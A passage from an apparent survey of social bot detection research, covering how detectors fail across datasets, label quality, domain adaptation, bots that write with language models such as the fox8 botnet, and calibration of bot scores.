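*Scalable and Generalizable Social Bot Detection through Data Selection* (2019) describes a broader experiment, in which random forests trained on one collection scored the accounts in another. In their 2024 handbook chapter, Yang and colleagues report that many pairs of collections gave low AUCs, some below 0.5. An AUC below 0.5 means the detector usually ranks humans above bots, so it would do better with its scores reversed. This can happen if the bots in one collection post constantly and its humans rarely post, while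 the other collection has the opposite pattern.

Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues ran a similar test on four collections with more than 1,200 features, including text and retweet networks. Recall fell more than precision. Humans mostly kept low scores when the model was trained on another collection, but bots no longer got high ones. Such a detector is therefore more likely to miss an unfamiliar bot than to flag an unfamiliar human as one.

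### Collections that one question can sort

Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023), in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, asked why detectors do so well on the datasets they are trained on. They trained decision trees that used at most four yes-or-no questions about an account, and compared them with the best published detector for each dataset. In ten comparisons, the tree's accuracy was within five percentage points of the best detector's in seven and within ten points in nine.

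They then trained random forests on all the collections except one and tested them on the one left out. The last column of this table gives the balanced accuracy in that test, which is the average of the share of bots and the share of humans that the detector labels correctly. Guessing would give about 50%.

| Collection | Questions in the small tree | Accuracy of the small tree | Best published accuracy | Balanced accuracy when left out of training |
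|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cresci-2017 (spambots and fake followers) | 1 | 98% | 100% | 84% |
| Midterm-2018 (US election hashtags) | 1 | 97% | 98% | 77% |
| TwiBot-20 | 1 | 82% | 87% | 55% |
| Honeypot | 2 | 91% | 99% | 57% |
| Gilani-2017 (Twitter's live stream) | 3 | 77% | 86% | 52% |
| RTbust-2019 (Italian retweeters) | 4 | 71% | 93% | 53% |

Rules learned from some collections mostly fail on the others, which suggests that the small trees did not succeed because a few simple differences separate bots from humans in general. The exceptions tend to be collections that share accounts with the training data or that the same research group put together. Hays and colleagues conclude that the detectors are largely learning how each collection was made.

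The rules the trees used support this. On Cresci-2017, one tree classified accounts only by whether they had used the word "earthquake". Those that had used it were human, because the collectors had taken them from an earlier project that used tweets to detect natural disasters. In the honeypot data, account creation date was an important cue because few of the bots were more than a month old when the collection began. On TwiBot-20, the tree checked whether Twitter had verified the account, and the collectors had automatically labelled verified accounts as human.

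A detector trained on spambots should not be expected to recognise fake followers, so Hays and colleagues compared collections containing the same kind of account. With a single question, they could tell which of two collections a fake follower came from with 97% accuracy. They could also use a small decision tree to tell which of six collections a human account came from, with a balanced accuracy of 43%, compared with 17% for guessing. Different sellers may well produce different fake followers, so such differences need not be mistakes by the collectors, but a detector trained on one seller's accounts could easily fail on another's.

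The argument has limits. The small tree was far behind the best detector on RTbust-2019. That detector used the time between retweets, which Hays and colleagues did not have. Their tests across collections used only four counts from each profile: followers, accounts followed, tweets, and Twitter lists that include the account. These tests therefore provide little evidence about how well text or network cues would transfer.

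### What this means for text and network cues

The earthquake rule uses a text cue, so an ablation on Cresci-2017 that removed the posts would remove that cue too. If accuracy fell sharply, part of the loss would come from a word that has nothing to do with automation. A researcher who didn't know this might take the whole loss as evidence that bots write differently from humans.

Network cues can have the same problem. The TwiBot-20 team started from well-known, verified users and worked outwards through their links. Hays and colleagues expect many verified users to follow each other. If they do, a graph neural network could identify some of the humans by their links to verified accounts, which may explain some of the accuracy that the graph adds on TwiBot-20.

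An ablation within one collection cannot show whether a gain comes from a real difference between bots and humans or from how the accounts were collected, because both affect the training and test accounts. A gain that recurs across collections from unrelated teams is much better evidence of a real difference. The gains from text and graphs in the previous section varied too much between collections to provide that evidence.

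### How good are the labels?

Even a detector that transferred perfectly would seem to make errors if the labels in the new collection were wrong. As mentioned earlier, Varol and colleagues' annotators agreed only 75% of the time, with a kappa of 0.41. The formula for kappa is

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 58% of accounts.

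They also give a rough idea of how often the labels are wrong. If each annotator is right with probability *a* and errs independently, two of them agree with probability *a*² + (1 − *a*)². This equals 0.75 when *a* is about 0.85. A perfect detector would then match one annotator's labels on 85% of accounts, so wrong labels may explain part of the fall in AUC from 0.95 to 0.85. If a convincing bot tends to fool both annotators, the labels are wrong more often than this calculation suggests.

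The annotators spent about 35 seconds on each account and agreed less often on accounts with high bot scores. Hays and colleagues also cite evidence that people are more likely to call an account a bot if they disagree with its opinions. A detector trained on such labels could learn this bias from the wording of political posts.

As described above, software produced nearly all of the labels in TwiBot-22. When a new detector disagrees with one of these labels, either could be wrong, but the test always counts the disagreement as the detector's error.

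Other collections label whole groups that are supposed to be all bots or all human, rather than judging each account. One consists of 17,882 bots that advertised pornography, and another consists of 5,918 celebrities. These labels are probably more reliable, but a detector trained on both collections could do well just by recognising famous accounts.

Correct labels can also go out of date. Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues examined 332 accounts labelled "human" that Botometer version 3 scored low and their new design scored high. They checked 50 by hand and found that most of the labels no longer fitted, because the accounts had been inactive for years, now posted spam or were controlled by outside applications. Three-quarters of the 332 came from the honeypot collection, which the team dropped from the training data for version 4. Because they checked only accounts on which the two models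 disagreed, the result does not show how common outdated labels are overall.

### Specialised forests and selected data

Version 4 has a separate forest for each type of bot, a design meant to improve detection of unfamiliar bots. Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues compared it with version 3 on six test collections. On average, recall rose from 42% to 84%, precision from 52% to 64%, and F1 from 47% to 73%.

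The averages overstate the improvement. Three of the six collections come from a critique of Botometer and partly overlap, and one of them has only 27 bots. Two also contain bots that were in version 4's training data, although the new design still beat version 3 after the team removed those bots from training. When the team pooled the test collections without duplicates, F1 rose only from 73% to 77%. The new design found more of the bots, raising recall from 77% to 86%, while precision stayed at 70%.

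Before releasing version 4, the team added most of these test accounts to its training data. This was sensible for a public tool, but the released version's AUC of 0.99 therefore comes from cross-validation on the same collections used to train it.

For BotometerLite, the developers instead tried using less data. Because some collections seemed to contradict each other, they trained a classifier on every combination of eight collections and compared the classifiers on cross-validation accuracy, accuracy on other collections and agreement with Botometer. The best classifier used only five of the eight.

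Yang and colleagues say that the chosen model did well on all three measures, but their chapter does not give its gain over training on all eight collections. They also used the other collections to choose the model, so its accuracy on them is probably a little higher than it would be on accounts not used in the choice.

### Teaching a detector to ignore the collection

Domain adaptation is a newer approach meant to make a detector rely on cues that different collections share. Qiao and colleagues designed MGDIL for this purpose. They trained it on 13 collections and tested it on two later ones, TwiBot-20 and Fox-2023.

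MGDIL first puts all the accounts into the same form. It writes out each profile as text, marking missing details as unavailable, and its summaries of the posts always cover theme, sentiment, emotional tone, style and purpose. Training the model that turns this text into an embedding then has three aims:

1. A classifier learns to tell bots from humans.
2. Another classifier tries to identify which collection an account came from. MGDIL reverses the training signal that this classifier sends back to the embedding, so the embedding changes in ways that make the collection harder to identify.
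3. Accounts with the same label but from different collections get more similar embeddings, while accounts with different labels get less similar ones.

Without the second and third aims, MGDIL's accuracy fell from 79.8% to 77.1% on TwiBot-20 and from 96.4% to 93.7% on Fox-2023. Both drops are somewhat larger than the standard deviation between training runs. The summaries worked better than the original posts, which sometimes gave worse results than using no posts.

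When a collection contains only bots, anything that identifies the collection also identifies its members as bots, so hiding the collection may remove useful evidence. Several of the 13 training collections contain only bots.

The result on TwiBot-20 also leaves much room for improvement. MGDIL's 79.8% is slightly below the 82% that Hays and colleagues got by checking whether an account was verified. However, they derived their rule from TwiBot-20's own training accounts, which MGDIL did not have.

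Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BotTrans*, adapted a graph neural network to a new network whose accounts have no labels. Their method works in three stages:

1. It links each labelled account to the five most similar accounts in other labelled networks, so that bots get more bots as neighbours and humans get more humans.
2. It gives more weight to labelled networks that resemble the new one in their accounts' features and in their patterns of links.
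3. It averages the resulting bot score with a measure of how much the account's features differ from those of its neighbours, on the assumption that bots stand out.

When trained on two labelled networks, BotTrans had an average F1 of 0.76, compared with 0.65 for an ordinary graph neural network without adaptation. When trained on nine, the figures were 0.80 and 0.71. Other adaptation methods achieved most of this gain, and BotTrans beat the best of them by only 0.02 to 0.03.

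The choice of networks also mattered. BotTrans reached 0.78 with the two most relevant networks and 0.73 with the two least relevant. Shi and colleagues ranked the networks using results from earlier transfer tests, which a researcher without labels for the new network could not run.

This was an easier test than one on a truly new collection. The ten networks all came from TwiBot-20, TwiBot-22 and MGTAB, so a detector could often learn from accounts that the same team had labelled in the same way. Shi and colleagues also assumed roughly equal numbers of bots and humans. With the same error rates, F1 would be lower in a population with fewer bots.

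### Do text or network cues transfer better?

The evidence does not settle whether the accuracy figures hold for new accounts. The closest to a direct comparison is Qiao and colleagues' test of simpler detectors alongside MGDIL. The table gives the simpler detectors' macro F1, which is the average of their F1 scores for bots and for humans.

| Evidence | Training data | TwiBot-20 | Fox-2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
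| Posts (RoBERTa) | Collections with posts | 48.9% | 79.9% |
| Profile (a simple neural network) | Collections with profile data | 70.3% | 52.4% |
| Posts, profile and links (BotRGCN) | One collection from 2015 | 55.3% | not tested |
| Posts, profile and links (RGT) | One collection from 2015 | 66.9% | not tested |

Posts transferred poorly to TwiBot-20 but well to Fox-2023, and the reverse was true of profiles. The graph detectors did better than posts alone on TwiBot-20, but they also used profile data and were trained on a different set of accounts. Their results also varied between training runs, with standard deviations of more than 11 percentage points. Any of these factors could have affected the results more than the links did.

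Text cues can fail on new accounts because bots change what they write about and how. Qiao and colleagues found that the bots in the 2015 and 2017 collections were fairly calm, those in TwiBot-20 were more often hostile, and those in Fox-2023, which use language models, were the most emotional and aggressive. A detector trained on the older bots to treat a calm tone as a sign of a bot could mistake newer ones for humans.

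Text can help with unfamiliar bots. In *How to Protect the Public Opinion Against New Types of Bots?*, Reubold, Escher and colleagues (2022) tested detectors on 20 sets of bots, leaving each set out of the training data in turn. A model that used 33 measures of activity and audience response averaged 72% accuracy. A larger model that also used the text of posts averaged 89%, although text alone had done worst in early tests. The larger model also had a second neural network for the activity data, so the text may not account for the whole gain. Reubold and colleagues did not test the pattern of links between accounts.

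BotTrans shows that a graph-based detector can adapt to a new network, but Shi and colleagues did not compare it with a detector that had the same account data and no links. The earlier test that added links to MGDIL's embeddings is weak evidence of how much links contribute, because TwiBot-20 has so few of them.

A fair test would involve training text and network versions of the same detector on the same accounts, then trying both on several collections from unrelated teams. Few collections record who follows whom, and building new ones that do would be expensive at X's current prices.

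## What happens when bots write with language models?

Semantic camouflage means making a bot's posts read like human writing so that text-based detection fails. Some older bots did this by copying tweets from real users. A large language model can instead write any number of new posts with little effort, and can vary them enough to defeat a detector that looks for repetition.

Camouflage can make text cues weaker evidence that an account is a bot. In an earlier example, a text cue appeared in 400 of 1,000 bots and 100 of 1,000 humans, so it multiplied the odds that an account was a bot by 4. If camouflage removes the cue from 250 of those bots, it multiplies the odds by only 1.5. A network cue with a likelihood ratio of 6 keeps that ratio as long as the bots' contacts stay the same. The network cue should therefore get more weight relative to the text cue, even though it is no more informative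 than before.

A detector that keeps its old weights also gives too much weight to the absence of the text cue. Before the change, 600 bots and 900 humans lacked the cue, so its absence was mild evidence that an account was human. Afterwards, 850 bots and 900 humans lack it, so its absence is almost no evidence.

### The fox8 botnet

Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, described 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT to write posts and replies. They found the accounts because the operator had carelessly let the bots tweet ChatGPT's standard refusal message, which identified it as an AI language model.

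Yang and Menczer searched for the phrase "as an ai language model" in tweets from October 2022 to April 2023 and found 9,112 accounts that had posted it. They checked 100 of these by hand and judged that 76 were probably people sharing ChatGPT's output. Several of the others kept linking to the same three websites, which were presented as news outlets and prompted visitors to install suspicious software. The 1,140 accounts that linked to at least one of these sites became known as fox8, after one of them.

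Individually, the accounts looked ordinary. On average they had 74 followers and followed 140 accounts, and most were over seven years old. They posted original tweets, replies and retweets, and some posted selfies stolen from other websites. Botometer gave almost all of them a score below 2.5 out of 5, so its recall at that threshold was nearly zero.

Botometer used network features as well as text, but the network features did not help. This may be because a detector that examines one account's contacts would find mostly accounts outside the botnet. Each bot had about 14 followers from the botnet, less than a fifth of its followers, and botnet members made up about a tenth of the accounts it followed.

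The pattern was much clearer across the whole group. Nearly all the bots had a similar number of followers from within the botnet, whereas follower counts normally vary enormously. Two fox8 accounts were also about 12 times as likely to be linked by a reply as two other accounts that had posted the phrase. But an investigator needs to know which accounts to compare before looking for such patterns, and in this case the list came from the leaked refusals.

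Yang and Menczer also tried programs that estimate how likely a text is to be machine-written. GPTZero gave nearly all the bots' tweets a probability close to zero, even the refusals. OpenAI's classifier did better when they averaged its scores over an account's tweets. It reached an F1 of 0.84 on the 1,140 bots and an equal number of humans, at a threshold chosen on the same accounts.

They then applied that threshold to 1,986 random Twitter accounts, and the classifier flagged 815 of them, or 41%. When they checked the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand, only a few looked suspicious. Many had just one or two very short tweets, and short texts such as "thank you" and "amen" scored over 60, more than the average fox8 bot.

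MGDIL, the detector that summarises an account's posts, did much better than Botometer on what appear to be the same bots, without having been trained on them. The near-zero recall therefore applies to Botometer as it was in 2023, when it had not been trained on bots of this kind.

Every account in fox8 had posted the telltale phrase. A more careful operator would have removed it with a simple keyword filter, and those bots would never have entered the sample. But similar leaks still occur. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) uses leaked prompt instructions and repeated text to study how an AI-driven influence campaign generated its material.

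### Language models as detectors and as a means of evasion

Language models can also detect bots. Feng, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Bot Say?*, gave language models an account's profile, posts and contacts and combined their answers by majority vote. After training on only 1,000 labelled accounts, the best version reached an F1 of 0.915 on TwiBot-20 and 0.792 on TwiBot-22, compared with 0.891 and 0.726 for the strongest earlier detector on each. The TwiBot-22 figures are higher than those quoted earlier partly because, judging by the paper's precision, recall and accuracy, about half of the accounts in this test were bots.

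Feng and colleagues also used language models to alter bots, changing their posts, the accounts they followed, or both. This lowered the performance of existing detectors by up to 29.6%. The largest drop was in BotRGCN, the graph neural network, and came from changing which accounts the bots followed. Performance fell much less for detectors built on language models.

This result weakens the case for relying on network cues once text becomes unreliable. But the experiment changed only outgoing links, which a bot's operator controls, and not incoming links from real people.

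### Replacing bots' posts with human ones

Qian and colleagues tested semantic camouflage in their 2026 paper on CSC, the detector that combines separate text, graph, profile and activity models. They replaced the text of selected TwiBot-22 bots with matched text from humans and left the bots' links, profiles and activity data unchanged. The test set was balanced, which normally means equal numbers of bots and humans.

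| Text model | Before replacement | After replacement |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.922 | 0.678 |
| Recall | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Precision (calculated from F1 and recall) | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| False positive rate (calculated, assuming equal numbers) | 17% | 17% |

The false positive rate is the same in both columns because the humans' posts did not change, so the whole loss comes from bots that the text model no longer caught. Qian and colleagues report that the graph model and the combined detector remained stable, but they give no figures for either.

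It is tempting to conclude that network evidence survives camouflage and text does not. The design of the test supports only part of that.

The result depends heavily on which bots were tested. A text model that finds every bot in a test set is doing far better than any text model does on TwiBot-22 as a whole, where CSC's own had an F1 below 0.6. Qian and colleagues do not explain how they selected the bots, but a recall of exactly 1.0 suggests that they chose ones the text model had already caught, in which case recall could only fall. The test therefore measures how much text evidence can be removed from bots that were detectable from their text, and many bots in TwiBot-22 had little such evidence to begin with.

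Recall after replacement is also surprisingly high, at 60%. The text model flagged about 17% of the humans in the test, so it should have flagged about 17% of the bots if their new text had been typical of those humans. Perhaps the matching favoured human posts that resembled the bots' own, or perhaps some of the original text remained. With typical human text, F1 would drop to about 0.25, so the published fall may understate the effect of bot text that the model can't distinguish from human writing.

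The stability of the graph model is harder to interpret because that model takes text embeddings as well as links and activity data, and the paper does not specify whether it also received the replacement text. If it did, the result is evidence that links and activity data can compensate for misleading text. Otherwise, the model received the same data as before, so its scores could not have changed.

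The combined detector could stay stable simply because its threshold is low. Suppose the text score has a weight of 0.3 and the other models' scores average 0.5 for some bot. If the text score falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the combined score falls from 0.62 to 0.38. CSC's threshold on TwiBot-22 was about 0.2, so the account would still count as a bot, but with a threshold of 0.5 the detector would miss it.

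Unlike the altered bots in this test, real bots cannot replace all their posts with a stranger's small talk, because an operator who advertises a cryptocurrency, for example, has to mention it sooner or later. But real bots can change their profiles and contacts along with their text. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test such combined changes, and they call the experiment a controlled proxy for real bots that use language models. They also don't report retraining the text model on the altered bots, which might have allowed it to learn new cues.

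### Evidence that text still works

In the same paper, Qian and colleagues report a contrary result on BotSim-24, a collection of bots that use language models. Qiao, Li and colleagues (2025) made the collection in *BotSim* by simulating bots that post and comment on their own. Text alone gave an F1 of 0.994, behaviour and graph data gave 0.987, and the combination gave 0.998. Qian and colleagues had removed names, user identifiers and the bots' character descriptions, any of which might have revealed which accounts were bots.

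Text written by a language model is not necessarily hard to detect. Even fluent text can have patterns, such as a typical length or phrases that recur often, and a classifier can learn them from enough examples.

But the text in this test came from profiles as well as activity. In the TRACE-Bot experiments, profiles alone worked much better than posts alone on BotSim-24. The two detectors process text very differently, but some of the 0.994 may well come from the profiles.

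TRACE-Bot relies on two machine-text detectors, Fast-DetectGPT and GLTR, to analyze posts. They measure how predictable a text's words are to a language model, since models tend to choose likely words more consistently than people do. Wang and colleagues run both detectors on every tweet, then record the mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum of each account's scores, along with the share of its tweets that score above a cut-off.

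As with other text features, the maximum score across an account's posts can reveal a bot that mixes generated posts with human-written ones. Because machine-text detectors make mistakes, Wang and colleagues treat the scores as supporting evidence rather than proof.

MGDIL's results are stronger evidence that text helps detect these bots. Summaries of the posts made MGDIL considerably more accurate on the fox8 bots, which it had not been trained on. The summaries may have captured what the bots were trying to do, which fluent writing does not hide even though it removes clumsy grammar as a clue.

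### Are simulated bots easier to detect than real ones?

The bots in a simulation usually share a language model and a set of instructions, while the humans they are compared with come from a real platform. Anything the simulation gets slightly wrong, such as the length of a typical comment, can then separate the two groups almost perfectly.

A bot's contacts are particularly hard to simulate. *Beyond Individual Mimicry* (2026) reports that bots in earlier simulations mostly lacked human-like networks, which made them easy for graph detectors to catch, and that both text and graph detectors worked less well when the simulated ties were more human-like.

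However, Qiao and colleagues found that methods that worked well on older datasets did worse on BotSim-24. This is compatible with the F1 of 0.994 from Qian and colleagues, who trained and tested their model on different parts of BotSim-24. The model could learn patterns specific to that simulation and might still miss a real botnet.

Wang and colleagues tested TRACE-Bot on both simulated and real bots, which allows a rough comparison. Its accuracy was about one percentage point higher on Fox8-23, which contains the real fox8 botnet, than on the simulated BotSim-24, so the real bots were, if anything, slightly easier to detect. But fox8 had a single careless operator, so its accounts may be about as uniform as simulated ones. Researchers can also label only the real bots that have been caught, which are probably easier to detect than the rest. Results on either kind of collection therefore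 probably overstate how well a detector would work on bots that nobody has found yet.

### Bots that change their contacts

A bot can also adapt its network over time. Most detectors use only the latest snapshot of an account's links. Suppose a bot follows 50 other bots in March, then by June drops 40 of them and follows 40 journalists. Its list looks fairly normal in June, but a detector that also had the March snapshot could detect that most of the list had changed.

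*BotDMM* (Duan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector for bots that write with language models. It uses a series of snapshots that record follows and unfollows, and the posts from each period. One part of the model processes content and another processes network structure. During training, a penalty discourages the two parts from learning the same information, which reduces double counting when text and network cues overlap.

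BotDMM also sorts accounts into humans, traditional bots and bots that use language models. Separating the two kinds of bot makes sense because they can differ from humans in opposite ways. A traditional bot may repeat itself far more than a person does, while a language model may produce text that is more varied and polished than most people's. A detector with a single "bot" class has to learn both patterns together.

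To analyze content, Duan and colleagues add a diagram of each post's meaning, which records who did what to whom and leaves out much of the exact wording. In their example, a language model rewrites a sentence and adds "maybe" and "totally", and both words appear as extra elements in the diagram. People hedge and exaggerate too, so one such difference is weak evidence, but a consistent pattern across many posts could be informative.

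Duan and colleagues report that BotDMM outperformed existing detectors. Using it on X today would be expensive, because each snapshot requires a new copy of the account's contact lists. At the prices given earlier, a year of monthly snapshots would cost $120 for an account with 1,000 links, not including the cost of collecting posts.

### Grouping posts by user, time and topic

A machine-text detector that is unreliable on single posts may still be useful when applied to many posts from the same account. Suppose it flags 60% of machine-written posts and 5% of human-written ones. One flagged post is weak evidence. But if the detector's errors are independent, an account with 20 machine-written posts has a 99.8% chance of getting at least six flags, while an account with 20 human-written posts has a chance of about 3 in 10,000.

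In *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, Grimme (2026) studied how to detect whole campaigns of machine-written posts. He used GPT to generate messages, placed them in real streams of posts and compared several detectors; RoBERTa did best. He then grouped the detections by user, time and topic. Grouping by topic and time can reveal a campaign even if each account posts only once, for example when 200 accounts post machine-written messages about the same candidate within an hour.

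The method recovered clear patterns in the synthetic campaigns, where Grimme knew which messages were artificial. He also applied it to data from the 2024 US presidential election and found increasing amounts of AI-generated content and coordinated activity. That finding is less certain because real election data has no list of true campaigns to check against. Ordinary users could also produce similar patterns, since people were starting to use AI for their own posts and many of them post about the same debate on the same evening.

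The calculation above also assumes that errors are independent, which is often unrealistic. If a detector mistakes one of a person's posts for machine writing because of their formal style, it will probably make the same mistake about their other posts. Grouping posts by user then makes a false alarm look more certain.

### Machine-written text does not make an account a bot

A machine-text detector answers a different question from a bot detector. One estimates how somebody produced a post, and the other estimates whether software controls the account. All four combinations occur:

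| | Human-written posts | Machine-written posts |
|---|---|---|
| **A person runs the account** | Somebody who writes their own posts | Somebody who has a chatbot draft or translate their posts |
| **Software runs the account** | A feed that posts newspaper headlines | A bot like those in fox8 |

Even a perfect machine-text detector would only separate the columns. It would miss the headline feed and flag the person who uses a chatbot.

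Text correctly identified as machine-written can still be posted mostly by people. In Yang and Menczer's sample of 100 accounts that had posted or retweeted a phrase typical of ChatGPT, only about 24 were likely bots. The share would be different for other kinds of machine-written text, since many people shared ChatGPT's refusals because they found them funny or interesting.

Text evidence also loses value as more people write with AI, because human writing can then show the same cues as bot writing. In the example at the start of this section, camouflage reduced the number of bots with a suspicious text cue from 400 to 150. If the cue is machine-like writing and 150 of the 1,000 humans now show it too, its likelihood ratio is 1 and it no longer helps distinguish bots from humans.

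Existing collections can hide this problem. The human posts in Fox8-23 date from years before ChatGPT, so the people who wrote them could not have used it. A detector trained on that collection could learn to treat all machine-written text as coming from bots, and then flag people who use a chatbot to correct their English.

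## When can a bot score be read as a probability?

A bot score can be read as a probability only if it matches how often accounts with that score are bots. That depends on the accounts as much as on the detector, so a score that is accurate for the accounts its developers tested it on can be much too high for a population with a smaller share of bots.

Formally, a detector is calibrated for a population if

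P(bot | *s* = *p*) = *p*

for every score *p* that it gives. The condition is about groups, so nobody can check a probability of 70% against one account.

### Measuring calibration

The usual check is a reliability diagram. To draw one, a researcher needs labelled accounts that the detector did not train on:

1. Sort the accounts into bins by score, for example ten bins that are each 0.1 wide.
2. For each bin, calculate the mean score and the share of accounts that are bots.
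3. Plot the share against the mean score, with one point per bin.

If the scores are perfectly calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal, apart from chance variation. Scores are too high where the points fall below the diagonal and too low where they fall above it.

The expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the diagram to one number:

ECE = Σ (*n*ₖ ÷ *N*) |*b*ₖ − *s*ₖ|,

where *N* is the number of accounts, and bin *k* has *n*ₖ accounts, a share of bots *b*ₖ and a mean score *s*ₖ. An invented example has 100 accounts in three bins:

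| Bin | Accounts | Bots | Mean score | Share of bots | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Middle | 30 | 9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| High | 20 | 12 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.15, so the scores are off by 15 percentage points on average. Here they are too high in every bin.

ECE depends on the choice of bins. If one bin contains some accounts with scores that are too high and others with scores that are too low, the errors can cancel. Two other measures avoid bins by comparing each account's probability *p*ᵢ with its label *y*ᵢ, which is 1 for a bot and 0 for a human:

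Brier score = (1 ÷ *N*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) = −(1 ÷ *N*) Σ [*y*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ + (1 − *y*ᵢ) ln(1 − *p*ᵢ)]

Lower is better for both the Brier score and negative log-likelihood (NLL). Giving every account a probability of 0.5 produces a Brier score of 0.25 and an NLL of 0.693, so a detector with higher values does worse than one that uses no information about the accounts.

NLL penalises confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. If a bot's score falls from 0.1 to 0.01, its Brier penalty rises only from 0.81 to 0.98, while its NLL penalty doubles from 2.3 to 4.6. *Certainly Bot Or Not?* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses NLL for this reason. It rejects ECE because neural detectors give most accounts scores close to 0 or 1, which leaves few accounts in some bins. Having few accounts in a bin makes its point on a reliability diagram less trustworthy, but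 it also gives that bin little weight in ECE. NLL's drawback is that it also improves when a detector gets better at separating bots from humans, so a lower NLL does not necessarily mean better calibration.

### Good ranking, wrong probabilities

AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If every account in the example has its bin's mean score, the AUC is 0.75. Replacing the mean scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 with the observed shares of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 keeps the accounts in the same order, so the AUC doesn't change. But the ECE falls from 0.15 to 0, the Brier score from 0.181 to 0.156, and the NLL from 0.544 to 0.480.

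A detector can also be perfectly calibrated but useless for finding bots. One that gave all 100 accounts a score of 0.26, the overall share of bots, would have an ECE of 0 and an AUC of 0.5.

Neural networks often classify well but give poor probabilities. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that their calibration got worse even as their classification errors fell. Wu, Peng and colleagues tested a bot detection method that randomly switches off parts of a network many times and averages the results. On TwiBot-20, it classified 86% of accounts correctly, about the same as the plain network. But its probabilities had a negative log-likelihood (lower is better) of 0.79, compared with 0.34 for the plain network. Giving every account a probability of 0.5 would have scored better, at 0.69.

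### Platt scaling

CSC applies Platt scaling to each of its models. This turns a score *p* into σ(*a* logit(*p*) + *b*), where the developers choose *a* and *b* to minimise NLL on validation data. Changing *a* makes the scores more or less extreme, and changing *b* moves them all up or down. In the example, *a* = 0.94 and *b* = −0.88 would turn 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 into 0.10, 0.29 and 0.60, which almost exactly match the observed shares. As long as *a* is positive, the order of the accounts and the AUC stay the same.

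Temperature scaling is the special case in which *b* is 0, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains. It leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged, so it could not correct the score in the example, where only 30% of the accounts with that score were bots. *How Do Social Bots Participate in Misinformation Spread?* (2024), a study of the Chinese platform Weibo, used temperature scaling and picked the temperature with the lowest ECE on validation data.

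*BotPercent* (2023) applied temperature scaling to every model in a system that estimates the share of bots in Twitter communities. Calibration is especially important for such estimates because the average of calibrated probabilities is the expected share of bots. In the example, the uncorrected scores average 0.41, which would give an estimate of 41 bots among the 100 accounts instead of the actual 26.

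Botometer adopted Platt scaling with version 3 in 2018. In their 2019 paper on that version, Yang and colleagues describe training a logistic regression on the random forest's raw scores and checking the result on a reliability diagram with 20 bins. The calibrated points were closer to the diagonal than the raw ones, and the calibrated scores were spread more evenly. Most raw scores had been near the middle of the scale, so users who looked up one account often thought the detector was unsure about it.

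The check used the training collections, so it doesn't show that the score is calibrated on other accounts. Even a score perfectly calibrated on those collections would have been too high for a typical Twitter account. Yang and colleagues describe their training data as roughly half bots, but 65% of the accounts they list are bots, a far higher share than on Twitter as a whole. They therefore added a separate Complete Automation Probability, which takes the rarity of bots into account.

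In a 2018 survey of 731 visitors to the Botometer website, over 80% said the scores were easy to understand. The question did not test whether respondents understood the scores correctly, and Yang and colleagues note that people who answer such surveys tend to be active users.

### CSC on TwiBot-22

Qian and colleagues compared CSC's averaged scores with and without Platt scaling. In this table, "chosen weights" are the weights that gave the best F1 on validation data.

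| Scores averaged | AUC | ECE | Brier | NLL | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw, equal weights | 0.7807 | 0.263 | 0.254 | 0.733 | 0.68 |
| Raw, chosen weights | 0.7808 | 0.264 | 0.255 | 0.737 | 0.70 |
| Calibrated, equal weights | 0.7807 | 0.090 | 0.170 | 0.553 | 0.18 |
| Calibrated, chosen weights | 0.7809 | 0.091 | 0.170 | 0.553 | 0.20 |
| Calibrated, with the inconsistency expert | 0.7809 | 0.086 | 0.169 | 0.547 | 0.21 |

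Platt scaling cut the calibration error by about two-thirds and left the AUC almost unchanged. Before calibration, the Brier score and the NLL were both worse than if every account had been given a score of 0.5, even though the detector ranked accounts fairly well. The raw scores were probably too high because Qian and colleagues weighted bots and humans differently when training the graph model. Extra weight on bots, the rarer class, raises a model's scores as if bots were more common.

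After calibration, the detector was better than a constant guess, but not by a wide margin. *BotUmc* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that 29.4% of the accounts in TwiBot-22's test set are bots. Giving every account that probability would produce a Brier score of 0.208 and an NLL of 0.606. CSC's Brier score of 0.169 is about a fifth lower.

An ECE of 0.086 means that the stated probabilities differ from the observed shares of bots by nearly nine percentage points on average. A gap of that size matters little at a score of 0.9, but at a score of 0.1 the true share could be almost twice the score or close to zero. The ECE doesn't show whether the scores are too high or too low, and because it is an average over all bins, the gap at any particular score could be larger or smaller.

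The threshold that maximizes F1 suggests whether the scores are too high or too low. F1 is twice the number of bots found, divided by the number of accounts flagged plus the number of bots that exist. Flagging one more account therefore raises F1, on average, if the chance that it is a bot is more than half the current F1. With perfect calibration, the best threshold would be half the best F1, or about 0.30 for CSC's F1 of 0.594. Qian and colleagues found that F1 peaked at a threshold near 0.2. This suggests that about 30% of the accounts with scores near 0.2 were bots, so those scores were about ten percentage points too low.

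One possible reason is a difference in the share of bots. TwiBot-22 as a whole has 14% bots, so if 29.4% of the 100,000 test accounts are bots, only about 12% of the other 900,000 are. Qian and colleagues fitted the calibration on some of those other accounts. If the accounts they used also had a smaller share of bots than the test set, the scores would be too low.

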